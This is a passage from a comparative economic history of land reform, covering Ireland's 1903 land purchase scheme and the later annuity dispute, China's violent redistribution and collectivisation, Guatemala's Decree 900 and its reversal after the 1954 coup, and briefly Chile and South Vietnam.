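Irish landlords received roughly the full value of their land or more, while most landlords in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan probably got about a third or less. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, so a reform had to pass the House of Lords, where many members owned large estates. The government therefore paid landlords enough to make them want to sell, and lent their tenants the whole price. By 1921, according to Mc Carthy's *From landlord to rentier* (2017), 9.2 million acres (3.7 million hectares) had changed hands under the Land Purchase Act of 1903 and its amendments. That was about 44 percent of the island. The loans ran for more than 60 years, and in 1932 a dispute over the repayments started a trade war between Britain and the new Irish state.

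### Rents fall before the sales begin

In the late 1870s bad harvests coincided with a flood of cheap grain from overseas, and the Land League organised Irish tenants to demand lower rents. Parliament responded in 1881 with a law that let a tenant ask a court to fix his rent for 15 years. The courts cut rents by about 21 percent on average in the first round of reviews and by another 19 percent in the second, so a rent of £100 in 1881 typically fell to £64.

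The state had also begun lending tenants money to buy their farms, and about 73,000 had bought them by 1903. From 1891 it paid the landlords in land stock, a bond guaranteed by the British government. The price of £100 of this stock fell from about £112 in 1897 to £94 in 1902 (Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin, *Capitalising on the Irish Land Question*, 2015), and landlords lost interest in selling. Tenants still wanted to buy, and nationalists in the south and the unionist T. W. Russell in Ulster both campaigned to make landlords sell (Cosgrove, *The Wyndham Land Act, 1903*, 2008).

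George Wyndham, the minister responsible for Ireland, refused to consider forcing landlords to sell. He wrote in 1902 that no landlord would sell at a large loss of income and no tenant would buy if the yearly payments exceeded his rent. That December, landlords' and tenants' representatives met in Dublin and agreed that tenants should become owners, with the state paying the difference between what landlords would accept and what tenants could pay. Wyndham based his bill on their report.

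### One farm under the 1903 act

Buyers and sellers quoted prices in "years' purchase", meaning multiples of the yearly rent. The average under the act was about 22.5. If a tenant's rent was £100 after two court reviews and he bought his farm at 22 years' purchase, the price was £2,200. The state lent him the full sum and paid the landlord in cash. The tenant then paid a land annuity of 3.25 percent of the loan, or £71.50 a year, instead of £100 in rent.

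Of each £3.25, £2.75 was interest and £0.50 went into a sinking fund, which built up savings to repay the loan. With half-yearly payments and interest at 2.75 percent, the fund reached £100 after 137 half-years, or 68.5 years:

0.25 × (1.01375¹³⁷ − 1) / 0.01375 ≈ 100

Over that time the farm cost £4,897 15s, the figure that the government gave Parliament in Hansard (1906).

The landlord also received a cash bonus of 12 percent of the price, here £264, which brought his total to £2,464. Invested at 3.5 percent, this earned £86 a year. The old £100 rent had never been all profit, because collecting it cost money and some tenants paid late or not at all. If those costs and losses came to £14, he was no worse off. Most of his creditors also could not claim the bonus, which mattered because many estates were deep in debt.

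Tenants gained less from the new terms than the lower payment suggests. In the five years before the act, farms had sold for 17.75 years' purchase on average, according to Hansard, and the annuity was 4 percent. At that price the same tenant would have paid £71 a year for 42.5 years, or about £3,018 in all. Under the act his yearly payment was almost the same, but he had to keep paying for 26 more years. Most of the benefit of the longer, cheaper loan went to the landlord through a higher price. Few buyers would live long enough to finish paying, so their children and grandchildren would have to.

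The price rules also favoured sellers. If a court had fixed the rent since 1896, the state lent without inspecting the farm as long as the annuity was between 10 and 30 percent below the rent. The price was therefore between 21.5 and 27.7 times the annual rent, so even the bottom of the range was above the old average. But the rule let the Land Commission, the state body that ran the scheme, rely on the courts' rent records instead of valuing hundreds of thousands of farms.

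Proving who owned an estate took longer because the deed records were in poor order. One landlord with farms in Longford and Wicklow waited almost ten years after his first talks with his tenants for the final payment. The sales were also less voluntary for tenants than for landlords, because once three-quarters of the tenants on an estate had agreed to buy, the rest could be made to buy or leave.

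In Parliament, the nationalist John Dillon agreed that landlords were getting too much but saw no other way to end the conflict. His party's leader, John Redmond, wanted a bonus fund of £20 million instead of £12 million. A Conservative opponent, Douglas Coghill, thought nationalists and unionists had united only because of "an alluring prospect of a raid on the British Treasury".

### Falling stock prices strain the scheme

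To pay landlords in cash, the government had to sell land stock to investors. The stock paid £2.75 a year on each £100 of face value, but investors paid an average of only £88.71 for it. To raise £2,200 for the farm above, the government had to issue stock with a face value of £2,480, on which the annual interest was £68.20. The tenant's £71.50 then left £3.30 a year towards repaying the debt, instead of the planned £11. If the stock sold for less than about £84.60, his payment would not cover the interest, and its average market price in 1907 was £84.49.

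The act made Irish taxpayers responsible for such shortfalls. The government could take the money from its grants to Irish public bodies, including county councils. In 1907 Kildare County Council lost £8,454 this way because of the sale of a single estate, the Duke of Leinster's. Merchants and labourers in the county who had not bought any land were helping to pay for their neighbours' farms. After protests the central government began to cover the shortfalls, but the law had not changed. A speaker in Hansard (1909) calculated that the sales already agreed, worth £50 million, would cost Irish ratepayers another £7 million or £8 million.

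The government also found it hard to sell enough stock. Wyndham had promised to raise no more than £5 million a year for the first three years. By the end of 1904 landlords and tenants had applied for over £19 million, and the Land Commission had paid out only £4.2 million. While they waited, landlords received 3.5 percent interest on the agreed price, but many were paying 4 to 6 percent on their own debts.

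Much of the money came from small savers. By 1913 the Post Office Savings Bank, whose deposits the government invested, held 44 percent of all land stock. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin conclude that the reform would have stopped without the state savings banks. These savers took little risk, because the British Treasury guaranteed the stock.

### The 1909 act

A new act in 1909 put the cost of the discount on the British state. The annuity rose to 3.5 percent, so a tenant willing to pay £71.50 a year could now offer only £2,043. The government paid landlords in new 3 percent stock and replaced the flat bonus with a graduated one, although according to Hansard, agreements made before 24 November 1908 kept the old 12 percent bonus. Sales slowed. Tenants bought about 195,000 farms under the 1903 act but only 61,000 under the acts of 1909 to 1919.

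The 1909 act also introduced compulsory purchase, mainly for the "congested districts", poor areas in the west where farms were too small to support a family. Cosgrove argues that turning tenants into owners did little for people there, because their farms stayed the same size. They needed some of the grazing land that landlords farmed themselves or let for 11 months at a time, but under a voluntary scheme landlords did not have to sell it. The 1903 act also did little for labourers or for farmers' sons who would not inherit. Between 1906 and 1909 many of the landless joined a campaign against the large grazing farms.

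### How much landlords received

The effective compensation rate depends mainly on whether the earlier rent cuts count as part of the landlord's loss. The table uses the £2,464 he received for the example farm.

| Basis for the farm's value | Value | Effective compensation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average sale price before the act (17.75 × £100) | £1,775 | 1.39 |
| The same multiple of the rent before 1881 (17.75 × £156) | £2,773 | 0.89 |

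The higher rate does not account for the courts' part in reducing the land's value. Mc Carthy argues that the state had treated landlords unjustly since 1881 and that the generous terms of 1903 partly made up for it. But the lower rate attributes the whole fall in rents to the courts, although cheaper imported food would have caused some of it anyway. The best estimate is therefore slightly above 1.

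Landlords got worse terms after 1909. At 1911 yields, £100 of the new stock was worth about £87, so a landlord who sold the same farm for £2,043 received about £1,790 before any bonus. This was still close to the old market price.

Evidence from England suggests that the state loans considerably sped up the transfer of land to Irish farmers. English landlords were also selling, without a state scheme, and the share of farmers who owned their land rose from 13 percent in 1909 to 37 percent in 1927. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin suggest that without the loans Ireland might have had half as many owner-farmers. Even that estimate may be too high, because Irish banks rarely lent against land. They could seldom sell a farm they had seized, since neighbours put pressure on anyone who tried to buy it.

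### Ireland stops paying Britain

At first the farmers repaid reliably. In 1919–20, after wartime inflation raised farm prices, less than 1 percent of the instalments due under the 1903 act were in arrears. Prices then fell while the annuities stayed the same, and by 1931–32 arrears had reached 15 percent in the Irish Free State, the self-governing state that took over most of the island in 1922. History Ireland's *When Dev defaulted* explains that the Free State government collected the annuities and sent them to Britain, while Northern Ireland kept its own annuities.

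Gahan (2017) says a campaign against the annuities helped Fianna Fáil win the 1932 election. The party's leader, Éamon de Valera, withheld the payment due that July. The annuities came to about £3 million a year, according to Troy's *British Imperialism Declares Economic War on Irish Free State* (1932). Troy was writing for a Communist newspaper, but the figure is plausible, since the state had lent nearly £100 million across the whole island before 1921, mostly at annuities of 3.25 to 4 percent.

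Britain put duties on Irish imports, mainly livestock, to recover the money, and Ireland retaliated with its own tariffs. Britain offered arbitration but insisted that the judges come from the Commonwealth, and de Valera refused.

The Irish government went on collecting annuities from farmers and kept the money. In 1933 it halved all annuities permanently and cancelled farmers' arrears. The buyer of the example farm, or his heir, now owed £35.75 a year, about a third of the original rent. But if he raised cattle for export, the British duties offset some of his gain. *The anti-annuity payment campaign, 1934–6* (2016) describes how some farmers then refused to pay their own government.

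The state had already paid the landlords, so they had no part in this dispute. The British guarantee still protected investors in land stock, and the average price of the stock rose from £66 in 1931 to £85 in 1933, mostly because interest rates had fallen. British taxpayers had to cover the missing payments.

In 1903 the Liberal MP Joseph Compton Rickett warned that Irish borrowers would use the debt to demand political concessions, and that Britain could do little about it: "You could not evict a country." Irish farmers were a small minority of voters in the United Kingdom, but in the Free State they were numerous enough to decide an election. Full compensation had secured the landlords' consent but left the farmers with a long debt, and after independence the farmers' own government could refuse to pass their payments on to Britain.

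The two countries settled in April 1938. Ireland paid £10 million to cancel the whole debt. RTÉ puts the debt at up to £100 million, but most of that was not yet due, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the discount. If Ireland still owed £3 million a year for 40 years, the payments were worth about £64 million at the 3.5 percent that land stock then yielded, and Britain accepted roughly a sixth of that. Britain had also collected duties on Irish goods for six years. It gave up its naval bases in Ireland too. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Land annuities, economic war and the Anglo-Irish Trade Agreement* attributes these terms partly to Britain's fear of a hostile neighbour if war broke out in Europe. The farmers kept their land and went on paying the halved annuities to Dublin.

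## China redistributes by violence, 1946–1956

Chinese landlords received nothing for their land, whereas Irish landlords had sold theirs for roughly its full value. Officials and villagers killed at least 200,000 people, perhaps as many as two million, while taking the land. *Land Reform and Collectivization (1950-1953)* reports that 300 million people received 700 million mu, or about 47 million hectares. Noellert (2020), in *Power over property*, gives similar totals. The redistributed land was nearly half of China's farmland, but a family of five received only about 0.8 hectares on average. By the end of 1956 most recipients had lost their fields to collective farms.

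Official statistics for 1950 show about 4 million landlord households. They made up 5 percent of the rural population and owned 38 percent of the farmland, an average of 9.6 hectares per household. Poor peasants and labourers made up more than half of the population and owned 14 percent. In a June 1950 speech, Liu Shaoqi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders, claimed that landlords and rich peasants together owned 70 to 80 percent (*The Agrarian Reform Law of the People's Republic of China*, Foreign Languages Press, 1950). In the official statistics, their combined share was 52 percent.

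### A work team arrives

Reform began in a village when a work team arrived, usually a few young party members and educated people from the cities. The team looked for poor villagers willing to speak in public and helped them run a peasants' association. By mid-1950 these associations had about 24 million members in eastern and central-southern China, and the party planned to train 180,000 officials there before the winter.

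The team and the association then sorted every household into a class. Landlords did little or no farm work and lived mainly on rent. Rich peasants farmed but also hired labourers or rented out land. Middle peasants lived mostly from their own fields, poor peasants had too little land to live on, and labourers had almost none. Villagers decided each case at a public meeting. Like Japan's village land commissions, this method relied on what neighbours knew about one another. Japanese landlords had seats on the commissions, but Liu wanted to keep landlords and rich peasants out of the Chinese associations. Chinese landlords and rich peasants could only attend the meeting and argue their case.

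The team then organized accusation meetings, known as struggle sessions. It first gathered villagers in small groups to talk about what they had suffered, a practice called "speaking bitterness", and chose the people to accuse, often in secret. Many villagers regarded rent as a legitimate debt, so the team also had to persuade them that landlords had wronged them. In an internal report that the CIA (1951) translated, a provincial party committee called for more teaching about how landlords lived off farmers' work and about the crimes landlords had committed.

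In Tongfu, a township in Anhui province, two brothers from the local elite had killed a couple's eldest son. Only five people would accuse them at first. The work team asked each accuser to recruit two more, and within two days it had over thirty. More than 400 villagers came to the meeting, where the brothers had to wear mourning clothes, and 28 people denounced them. The crowd called for execution by shooting, and officials sent the case to a court. Across Anhui and neighbouring Jiangsu, about two-thirds to three-quarters of people attended such a meeting, but fewer than 6 percent made an accusation at one.

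Finally, officials listed each household's property and took the landlords' fields, draught animals, tools, surplus grain and spare houses. The association divided them among poorer households, and the government issued new title deeds.

### Wartime practice and the law of 1950

The Communist Party began confiscating land on a large scale in 1946, during its civil war with the Nationalists. A directive of May 1946 told officials to leave most rich peasants' land alone, but many officials took it anyway. In October 1947 the party approved the practice in a new land law, which called for dividing all land equally per person. Chinese History for Teachers' *Chinese Land Reform (土地改革) Overview* quotes the historian Frank Dikötter, who writes that villagers in some places branded one person in five a landlord. William Hinton, an American observer, reported that people in one northern village beat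 at least a dozen supposed landlords and rich peasants to death.

Liu defended the seizures from rich peasants as a wartime necessity, because the army needed poor villagers to supply soldiers, grain and labour. He admitted that inexperienced officials had mistaken rich peasants for landlords and middle peasants for rich ones. By June 1950 the party had largely finished land reform in areas with a rural population of 145 million, and the fighting on the mainland was nearly over.

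The Agrarian Reform Law of 30 June 1950 was milder.

| | Wartime practice, 1946–1948 | Law of 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich peasants | Lost surplus land and goods | Kept the land they farmed and usually small plots they rented out |
| Landlords' other property | Often confiscated | Protected, including shops and factories |
| Land left to landlords | Varied by place and year | A share equal to other villagers' |
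| Punishment | Often at mass meetings | By county tribunals; the law banned indiscriminate beating and killing |

The law also cancelled any sale or gift of land that a landlord had made since the Communists took control of the area. The effective compensation rate was zero, but at national averages, a landlord household that received an equal share would have kept about 1.2 of its 9.6 hectares.

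### Why the violence continued

The party gave up on peaceful reform within months. China entered the Korean War in October 1950, and its leaders feared that landlords would side with the Nationalists if the war went badly. They also wanted recruits for the army. Liu himself now said that the "loud gongs and drums" of the war would drown out the noise of class struggle. In December the party's bureau for eastern China told officials to go all out to mobilise the masses. In 1951 Mao Zedong, the party's leader, warned against correcting excesses too early. External pressure made this reform more violent, although no foreign government had asked for a reform.

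The party still tried to limit the violence, but failed. Its eastern bureau prohibited "reckless beating and killing" and told officials to keep the number of targets small. According to Stanford University Press's table of contents for *Land Wars*, the historian Brian DeMare argues that leaders found the violence hard to control because they asked for limited struggle while insisting that a rural revolution required it. Officials who held back risked criticism for protecting landlords. In Qingpu county, near Shanghai, beatings killed 17 people within days.

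### How many people died

Nobody kept a full count, and the killings overlapped with a separate campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" from 1950 to 1953.

| Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 712,000 | Executions in the campaign against counter-revolutionaries | Internal report by the deputy minister of public security, 1954 |
| 830,000 | Both campaigns, before 1954 | Remark by the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, to a sympathetic journalist |
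| 200,000–800,000 | Land reform alone | Estimate by the historian Benedict Stavis, 1978 |
| At least 1.5–2 million | Land reform, 1947–1952 | Estimate by Dikötter, who worked in party archives |
| 14–15 million | Both campaigns | Report by an American trade union committee with CIA funding, 1952 |

The first figure is the best documented, but it counts state executions, including those in cities, rather than all deaths from land reform. It leaves out suicides, deaths from unauthorised beatings and everyone killed during the civil war. The historian Yang Kuisong argues that the true number of executions was higher, because local officials hid some of them after Mao mildly criticised excessive killing in 1951. The highest figure deserves no weight, because the committee cited no sources.

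Another official, Deng Zihui, estimated that courts had sentenced 15 percent of landlords to death. That is about 600,000 people if he counted one landlord per household, or 3.3 million if he counted all 22 million members of landlord households. Not everyone sentenced was executed. *Land Reform and Collectivization (1950-1953)* says that about a million former landlords were executed, which is a reasonable middle figure, though the true number could be half or twice that.

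### Purpose or by-product

The political scientist Jeffrey Javed thinks the violence was a way of building the state. According to Tao's review of Javed's book *Righteous Revolutionaries*, Javed argues that party workers reminded villagers how local powerholders had broken shared moral rules, and used the villagers' anger to destroy the old elite's standing. Villagers who took part also came to see themselves as on the party's side. Mao similarly thought that peasants who killed their oppressors would be tied to the revolution in a way that spectators were not.

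Javed's data come from the histories of 250 eastern counties. Inequality in landholding did not predict how many people a county targeted in accusation meetings. Counties where the army had defeated armed opponents before the reform began targeted more people, as did counties with more productive land. In Fengyang, where armed groups were still attacking officials, the crowd laughed at the accusers at one meeting, and the landlords lay down in the sun at another. Fengyang had 1.4 targets per thousand residents, compared with 4.1 in Huaining, where the army had regained control.

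If the violence had come mainly from a weak state losing control of angry villagers, the pattern should have been the reverse. But Javed counted targets, not deaths, and the county histories probably missed many unplanned killings. He also found that counties with more targets later recruited more soldiers for the Korean War. He takes this as a sign that the violence bound villagers to the party, but a well-organised county could have been better at both targeting people and recruiting soldiers.

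The rival explanation gives more weight to quotas and private motives. commonprogram.science's *The Common Program of The People's Republic of China 1949-1954* reports that the government often set quotas for arrests and executions in the campaign against counter-revolutionaries, which led to hurried and sometimes invented convictions. The national guideline was one execution per thousand people. One district executed 2.35 per thousand, and the official total implies a rate of about 1.3.

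In an interview with Loubere in *Land Wars*, DeMare adds that work teams had to find landlords and rich peasants in every village, even those with no real exploiting class. Local officials also used the meetings to gain wealth and power. Tao points to a result in Javed's own research that fits this account. A larger share of households received the landlord label in Fengyang, where land was fairly evenly distributed, than in Baoshan, where it was not. Most of the people attacked in Fengyang were not landlords, which makes it harder to see how the meetings there could have turned villagers against landlords as a class.

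Quotas, greed and old feuds explain many of the individual deaths and why some places went further than the leaders wanted, but not why the party insisted on accusation meetings across the country. The leaders also set the quotas. The best evidence that the violence had a purpose beyond taking land is a pilot that the eastern bureau ran after the 1950 law. Officials prosecuted only the landlords with the worst records and explained the policy to the rest, who did not resist. The party judged the pilot a complete success, so it chose to hold violent meetings even though it knew it could take the land in those places without them.

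### The new owners lose their land

The 1950 law gave the new owners the right to manage, buy, sell and rent out land freely. These rights were stronger on paper than those of Japanese farmers, who needed official permission to sell, but in practice they lasted about five years.

Collectivisation began with mutual-aid teams, in which households shared labour and animals but kept their own fields. From 1953 the party increasingly pressed households to join co-operatives, which farmed the members' land as one unit and paid them partly for the land they had contributed. In 1955 and 1956 it moved most of them into "advanced" co-operatives, which owned the land and paid members only for their work. By the end of 1956 nearly nine in ten farm households belonged to one. Like the landlords before them, these households received no compensation for their land.

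The co-operatives legally owned the land, but the party controlled them and the state fixed the price of the grain they had to deliver. Members could no longer sell their land, rent it out or farm it as they chose. This reversed the redistribution, but the land went to the state in all but name, not back to the landlords. In 1958 the party merged the co-operatives into much larger communes. When it broke up part of that system in 1962, it gave ownership to production teams, which were groups of neighbouring households, rather than to individual families.

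*Agricultural Co-operation in China* (Foreign Languages Press, 1959), an official account, traces the co-operative movement to a "struggle between two roads", capitalism and socialism, after land reform. The party feared that successful farmers would become a new class of rich peasants. Surveys of 23 northern villages give little support to this fear, as many poor households had become middle peasants but few had become rich. Collectivisation was also the party's aim from the start. Liu had said in 1950 that the party would protect rich peasants only until conditions were ripe for mechanised and collective farming, which he expected to take a somewhat long time. Most villages still had no tractors when collectivisation took place.

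The party organisation that had taken the landlords' land could also take everyone else's. By 1953 the party had members and allies in most villages, and farmers had no independent courts or contested elections to help them defend their deeds. They had also seen what happened to people the party called class enemies. The class labels remained even after the differences in property they were based on had gone. An elderly man told DeMare that he had gone to college and served in the army as a poor peasant's son, while a friend whose father was labelled a rich peasant never had a chance to leave their village.

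North Vietnam followed the Chinese model from 1953 to 1956, in five waves that affected more than four million people. Its law provided for paying some landlords in bonds, but officials again sorted villagers into classes and executed many of those they called landlords. Hungarian diplomatic records show at least 1,337 executions. The historian Edwin Moïse put the total at about 13,500, and an economist who found a document in the party archives reported 15,000. Claims of up to 200,000 relied largely on South Vietnamese propaganda. In August 1956 the country's leader, Ho Chi Minh, admitted serious errors and apologised, and by 1958 the government had returned land to many people it had wrongly classified. It then moved farmers into co-operatives, and 86 percent of them had joined by 1961.

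## Guatemala's reform is reversed, 1952–1954

Guatemala's reform lasted two years. The government took about 570,000 hectares, mostly idle land on large estates, and gave it to some 100,000 families, roughly a sixth of the population. The CIA then organised a coup, and the next government undid nearly all of the redistribution. Guatemalan farmers lost their land because a foreign power removed the government behind the reform, unlike Chinese farmers, whose land was taken back by the same party that had distributed it.

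Before the reform, 2 percent of Guatemalans controlled more than 72 percent of the arable land, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952-1954. Guatemala* (2003), a collection of declassified records. Owners cultivated less than 12 percent of all private land. Jacobo Árbenz, an army officer, won the 1950 presidential election on a promise of land reform. He drafted a law with help from Guatemala's small Communist party, and Congress passed it as Decree 900 on 17 June 1952. Its stated aim was to replace "feudal" estates with capitalist farming and prepare the country for industry.

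### Which land the state could take

| Size of farm | Land the state could take |
|---|---|
| Up to 90 hectares | None |
| 90 to 270 hectares, at least two-thirds cultivated | None |
| 90 to 270 hectares, less than two-thirds cultivated | Idle land |
| Over 270 hectares | Idle land |

The law exempted pasture in regular use, but in practice officials often took land that owners rented out. The state also distributed its own coffee plantations. Recipients could generally get either ownership or lifetime use of a plot, but on the state plantations they could get only lifetime use. Lifetime use stopped the old landlords from buying the land back, but it left the title with the state.

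The process began when someone who wanted land reported an estate to a local committee, which inspected it within about three days. The local peasant organisation chose three of the five committee members, so, unlike Japan's tenants, it didn't need an ally to form a majority. A departmental commission then heard the owner's defence. The owner could appeal to a national council and finally to the president, but not to a court.

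The committees' haste caused mistakes. *Contradicción económico social en los alcances y límites de la aplicación* (Calderón Tobar, 1995) is a study of 81 files from Jutiapa, a south-eastern department of mostly medium-sized farms. The committee at one farm, El Molino, reported 542 hectares, but the family's title deeds showed 281. The departmental commission accepted the deeds but still took 129 hectares, although the family had documented its crops and cattle.

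Calderón Tobar considers this illegal, partly because each of El Molino's several heirs owned well under 90 hectares. That argument is weak, because the exemption he quotes covers farms of up to 90 hectares, whoever owns them. The evidence about cattle is stronger. He also argues that such cases drove owners of medium-sized farms to ally with the large landowners. The commission ruled on El Molino on 17 June 1954, the day before the invasion that ended the reform.

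### Paying owners what they had declared

Owners received 25-year bonds at 3 percent interest, based on the value they had last declared for tax. Calderón Tobar's files show how officials calculated compensation. The owner of a farm called La Isleta had declared its 387 hectares at 1,000 quetzales, when a quetzal was worth a dollar. The state took 268 hectares, or 69.3 percent of the farm, and set his compensation at 693.41 quetzales, about $2.60 a hectare.

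In principle, this rule gives owners a reason to declare the full value of their land. Suppose a farm is worth $10,000 and the land tax is 1 percent a year. An owner who declares only $2,500 saves $75 a year in tax but loses $7,500 if the state buys at the declared price. He can expect to gain from this only if he thinks the chance of a purchase in any one year is below 1 percent.

Guatemalan owners had declared the value of their land before the law existed, when they had little reason to expect a purchase at that price. They lost nothing by declaring a low value, so their declarations showed little about what the land was worth. Japan's capital levy of 1946 carried a similar threat of purchase, but taxpayers there knew about it when they filled in their forms.

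The government thought that owners could hardly object to being paid the value on which they had paid tax. In March 1953 its ambassador in Washington, Guillermo Toriello, told American officials that he had lost land himself and considered the declared value just payment (Fisher, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1953). Árbenz lost about 690 hectares of his own. The rule looked confiscatory to other owners because the penalty was so much larger than the offence. In the example, an owner who under-declares for 20 years saves $1,500 in tax and then loses $7,500.

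### The United Fruit Company's claim

The United Fruit Company, an American firm that grew bananas on both coasts, lost more land than any other owner. In early 1953 the government ordered it to give up about three-quarters of its Pacific plantations at Tiquisate. Time magazine reported that the order covered 51,000 hectares of woods and brush, 35,000 leased to others, and 5,000 lent to the company's workers for growing food. The company kept its bananas, oil palms and dairy pastures.

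The government offered $594,572 in bonds for the final area of about 94,700 hectares. Time reported that the company unofficially valued the land at $11.5 million and called the offer "practically confiscation". Time also reported that the US government formally claimed $15,854,849 on the company's behalf in 1954. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the company had bought the land about 20 years earlier for $1.48 an acre, or $3.66 a hectare.

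The table shows the estimated effective compensation rate, assuming yearly interest, repayment of the principal after 25 years, and a market interest rate of 6 percent. Under these assumptions, bonds with a face value of $100 were worth about $62.

| Basis for the land's value | Value per hectare | Effective compensation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price the company had paid | $3.66 | 1.06 |
| Value declared for tax | $6.28 | 0.62 |
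| Company's unofficial valuation | $121 | 0.03 |
| American claim | $167 | 0.02 |

Much of the gap came from the company's own tax declaration. According to EBSCO, the authorities had allowed it to declare a very low value. Owners across the country were due more than $8 million for about 607,000 hectares, or about $13 a hectare, twice the company's rate. The rest of the gap came from the company's plans for the land. Panama disease, a fungal infection, gradually ruined banana fields, so the company kept forest in reserve for new plantations. It valued that forest partly for the bananas it might grow there later, whereas a local buyer would have valued it only as woods and brush.

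The land's market value is unknown. The tax figure was probably too low and the American claim too high, since each served the company's interests when it was made. If the land was worth $25 a hectare, less than a sixth of the claim, the effective rate would have been about 0.15, similar to the rate for many Korean bondholders.

The United States insisted that compensation be "adequate, effective and prompt", the standard it had set after Mexico took over American oil companies in 1938. President Eisenhower suggested that an international panel, perhaps headed by a Latin American, could settle the claim. Cabot recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs* that Guatemala considered the issue a matter of national sovereignty. Toriello did offer a practical concession, that the company could rent nationalised land if it needed more.

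In August 1953 the government ordered the company to give up another 70,000 hectares, this time on the Atlantic side. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Guatemala to the Department of State*, the American ambassador, Schoenfeld, reported that this would leave the company 36,000 hectares there, only 1,600 of them planted with bananas. The two orders covered about 29 percent of all the land taken under the reform. In his memoirs, an extract of which the CIA kept on file, Eisenhower put the company's share at two-thirds.

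### Land seizures and the Supreme Court

Estimates of how many families received land range from 87,000, in Time's *GUATEMALA*, to the more usual 100,000. At the higher count, the average family received 5.7 hectares, more than ten times the average plot of public land sold in Taiwan. A new state bank lent recipients $3.4 million in 1953, and they had repaid about 90 percent by July 1954. Maize and coffee harvests rose, although 18 months is too short a time to credit the reform with much of the increase. Gleijeses (2009), in *The Agrarian Reform of Jacobo Arbenz*, considers the reform the most successful in Central American history.

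Some peasants occupied estates without waiting for the committees, and a few burned pasture so that officials would class it as idle. Rival groups fought over the same fields, and landlords closed private roads to keep union organisers away from their workers. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) describes attacks on landholders as common, but Neale Pearson, who studied the peasant movement, judged that illegal occupations and burnings were isolated. Nobody kept a full count, but there was far less violence than in China's land reform.

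The worst constitutional dispute came in early 1953, when the Supreme Court accepted a landowner's case and halted the reform because the law gave the courts no role. At Árbenz's urging, Congress dismissed the four judges responsible, and one person died in the protests that followed. The dismissals let the transfers continue, but owners could no longer expect an independent hearing. In Japan, by contrast, landlords could sue over the price, and the eventual ruling against them by Japan's Supreme Court gave the settlement legal authority.

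### The coup

American planning began before the land law. A 1953 CIA paper, which the U.S. Department of State later published, dates the first meetings about Guatemala to November 1951. In April 1952 Nicaragua's president, Anastasio Somoza, told aides to President Truman that he and an exiled Guatemalan colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas, could deal with Árbenz if the United States supplied weapons. The would-be rebels had money from Nicaragua, the Dominican Republic and United Fruit. The CIA set the plan for 15 November 1952, but the State Department stopped it when the arms were already on their way to New Orleans.

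Eisenhower took office in January 1953, and his administration authorised a new operation on 12 August, according to the notes in the U.S. Department of State's *Guatemala, 1952–1954*. Guatemalan officials notified United Fruit of the second order the same day, so it can hardly have prompted the decision.

Castillo Armas crossed the border on 18 June 1954 with about 480 men, against a Guatemalan army of around 5,000. But CIA planes bombed targets in Guatemala while a propaganda campaign tried to convince the public that the government was collapsing. Army officers feared that defeating the rebels would bring an American invasion. Árbenz resigned on 27 June, and in July Castillo Armas became president and repealed Decree 900.

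The new government restored all of United Fruit's land and reversed about 95 percent of the redistribution. The percentage is approximate because officials destroyed records of the reform. Castillo Armas later started a much smaller land programme under tighter official control. The State Department's history of this period, published in 1983, left out the CIA's role. The department documented that role in a new volume 20 years later.

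### The company, Communism and the army

Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argued in *Bitter Fruit* (1982) that United Fruit played a decisive part in persuading Eisenhower's administration to act. According to the Foreign Service Journal, there is no proof that the company helped organise or carry out the 1954 coup. Declassified records complicate both positions because they show that company money was behind the 1952 plan, but also that the CIA was at work more than a year before the company lost any land. The early start does not rule out the company's influence, because United Fruit had been in conflict with the government over labour law since 1947. Other American firms were also in dispute with Guatemala. Leddy, a State Department official, listed a tax claim against the railway and pressure on the electricity company.

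American officials said Communism concerned them more than the United Fruit dispute did. In the March 1953 meeting with Toriello, Assistant Secretary John Moors Cabot called the dispute a subsidiary problem that could be settled once Guatemala dealt with Communist infiltration. Toriello predicted that the campaign against his country would last as long as the reform did, even if every Communist disappeared.

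A State Department intelligence report of January 1953 estimated that Guatemala's Communist party had under 1,000 members and held four of the 58 seats in Congress, and judged that Árbenz could break it whenever he wished. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Information Report* (1952) described him as convinced that he was using the Communists for his own ends. But the State Department report also credited the party's leader with drafting the land law and found Communists running much of the reform in the countryside, where they might recruit thousands of grateful peasants. Ladejinsky had expected land to turn Japanese farmers against Communism, whereas American officials expected Guatemala's Communists to get the credit for the reform there.

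Bolivia's land reform of August 1953, like Guatemala's, paid owners in 25-year bonds at the value they had declared for tax. Yet U.S. Department of State records show that Cabot spoke sympathetically of Bolivia's problems and of American aid for it, while criticising Guatemala over both expropriation and Communism. The terms of compensation were therefore not enough to turn Washington against a reform. The comparison cannot fully separate fear of Communism from concern for United Fruit, because Bolivia's reform threatened no American landowner of that size. On balance, fear of Communism best explains the decision to overthrow Árbenz, and the company's complaints reinforced it.

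Neither motive explains why such a small invasion succeeded. An American intelligence estimate of March 1952 found the army loyal to Árbenz, though increasingly uneasy about the Communists, and in September 1953 the CIA still thought its original military plan had little or no chance of success if launched immediately. The agency then worked to win over Guatemalan officers, and from 11 May 1954 it focused that effort on getting them to defect. Some officers also resented the reform because peasant organisers were competing with them for power in the countryside. The 100,000 families who had gained land were too scattered and poorly armed to take the army's place.

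### Chile's partial reversal

Chile's reform began in 1962 with support from parties of the left, centre and right, and from the United States. It sped up under the socialist president Salvador Allende, whose government the United States worked to undermine. Chilean officers overthrew him in September 1973 and ended the reform. Their government returned somewhat under a third of the expropriated land to its former owners, then divided much of the rest into family plots or sold it.

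Chile's new rulers wanted private commercial farms, and both family plots and restored estates suited that aim. Much of the land was still in collective settlements, so some members became individual owners for the first time after the coup. Many soon sold their plots because they lacked credit and farm supplies. The United States had helped land reform survive in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but in Chile, as in Guatemala, it turned against the government carrying out the reform.

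## South Vietnam tries twice, 1956 and 1970

South Vietnam attempted land reform twice with American support. The first reform, in 1956, let each landlord keep 100 hectares and transferred less than 300,000 hectares in 11 years. The second, in 1970, gave tenants titles to a million hectares in three years and charged them nothing. North Vietnam conquered the country in 1975, so the new owners had held their titles for five years at most.

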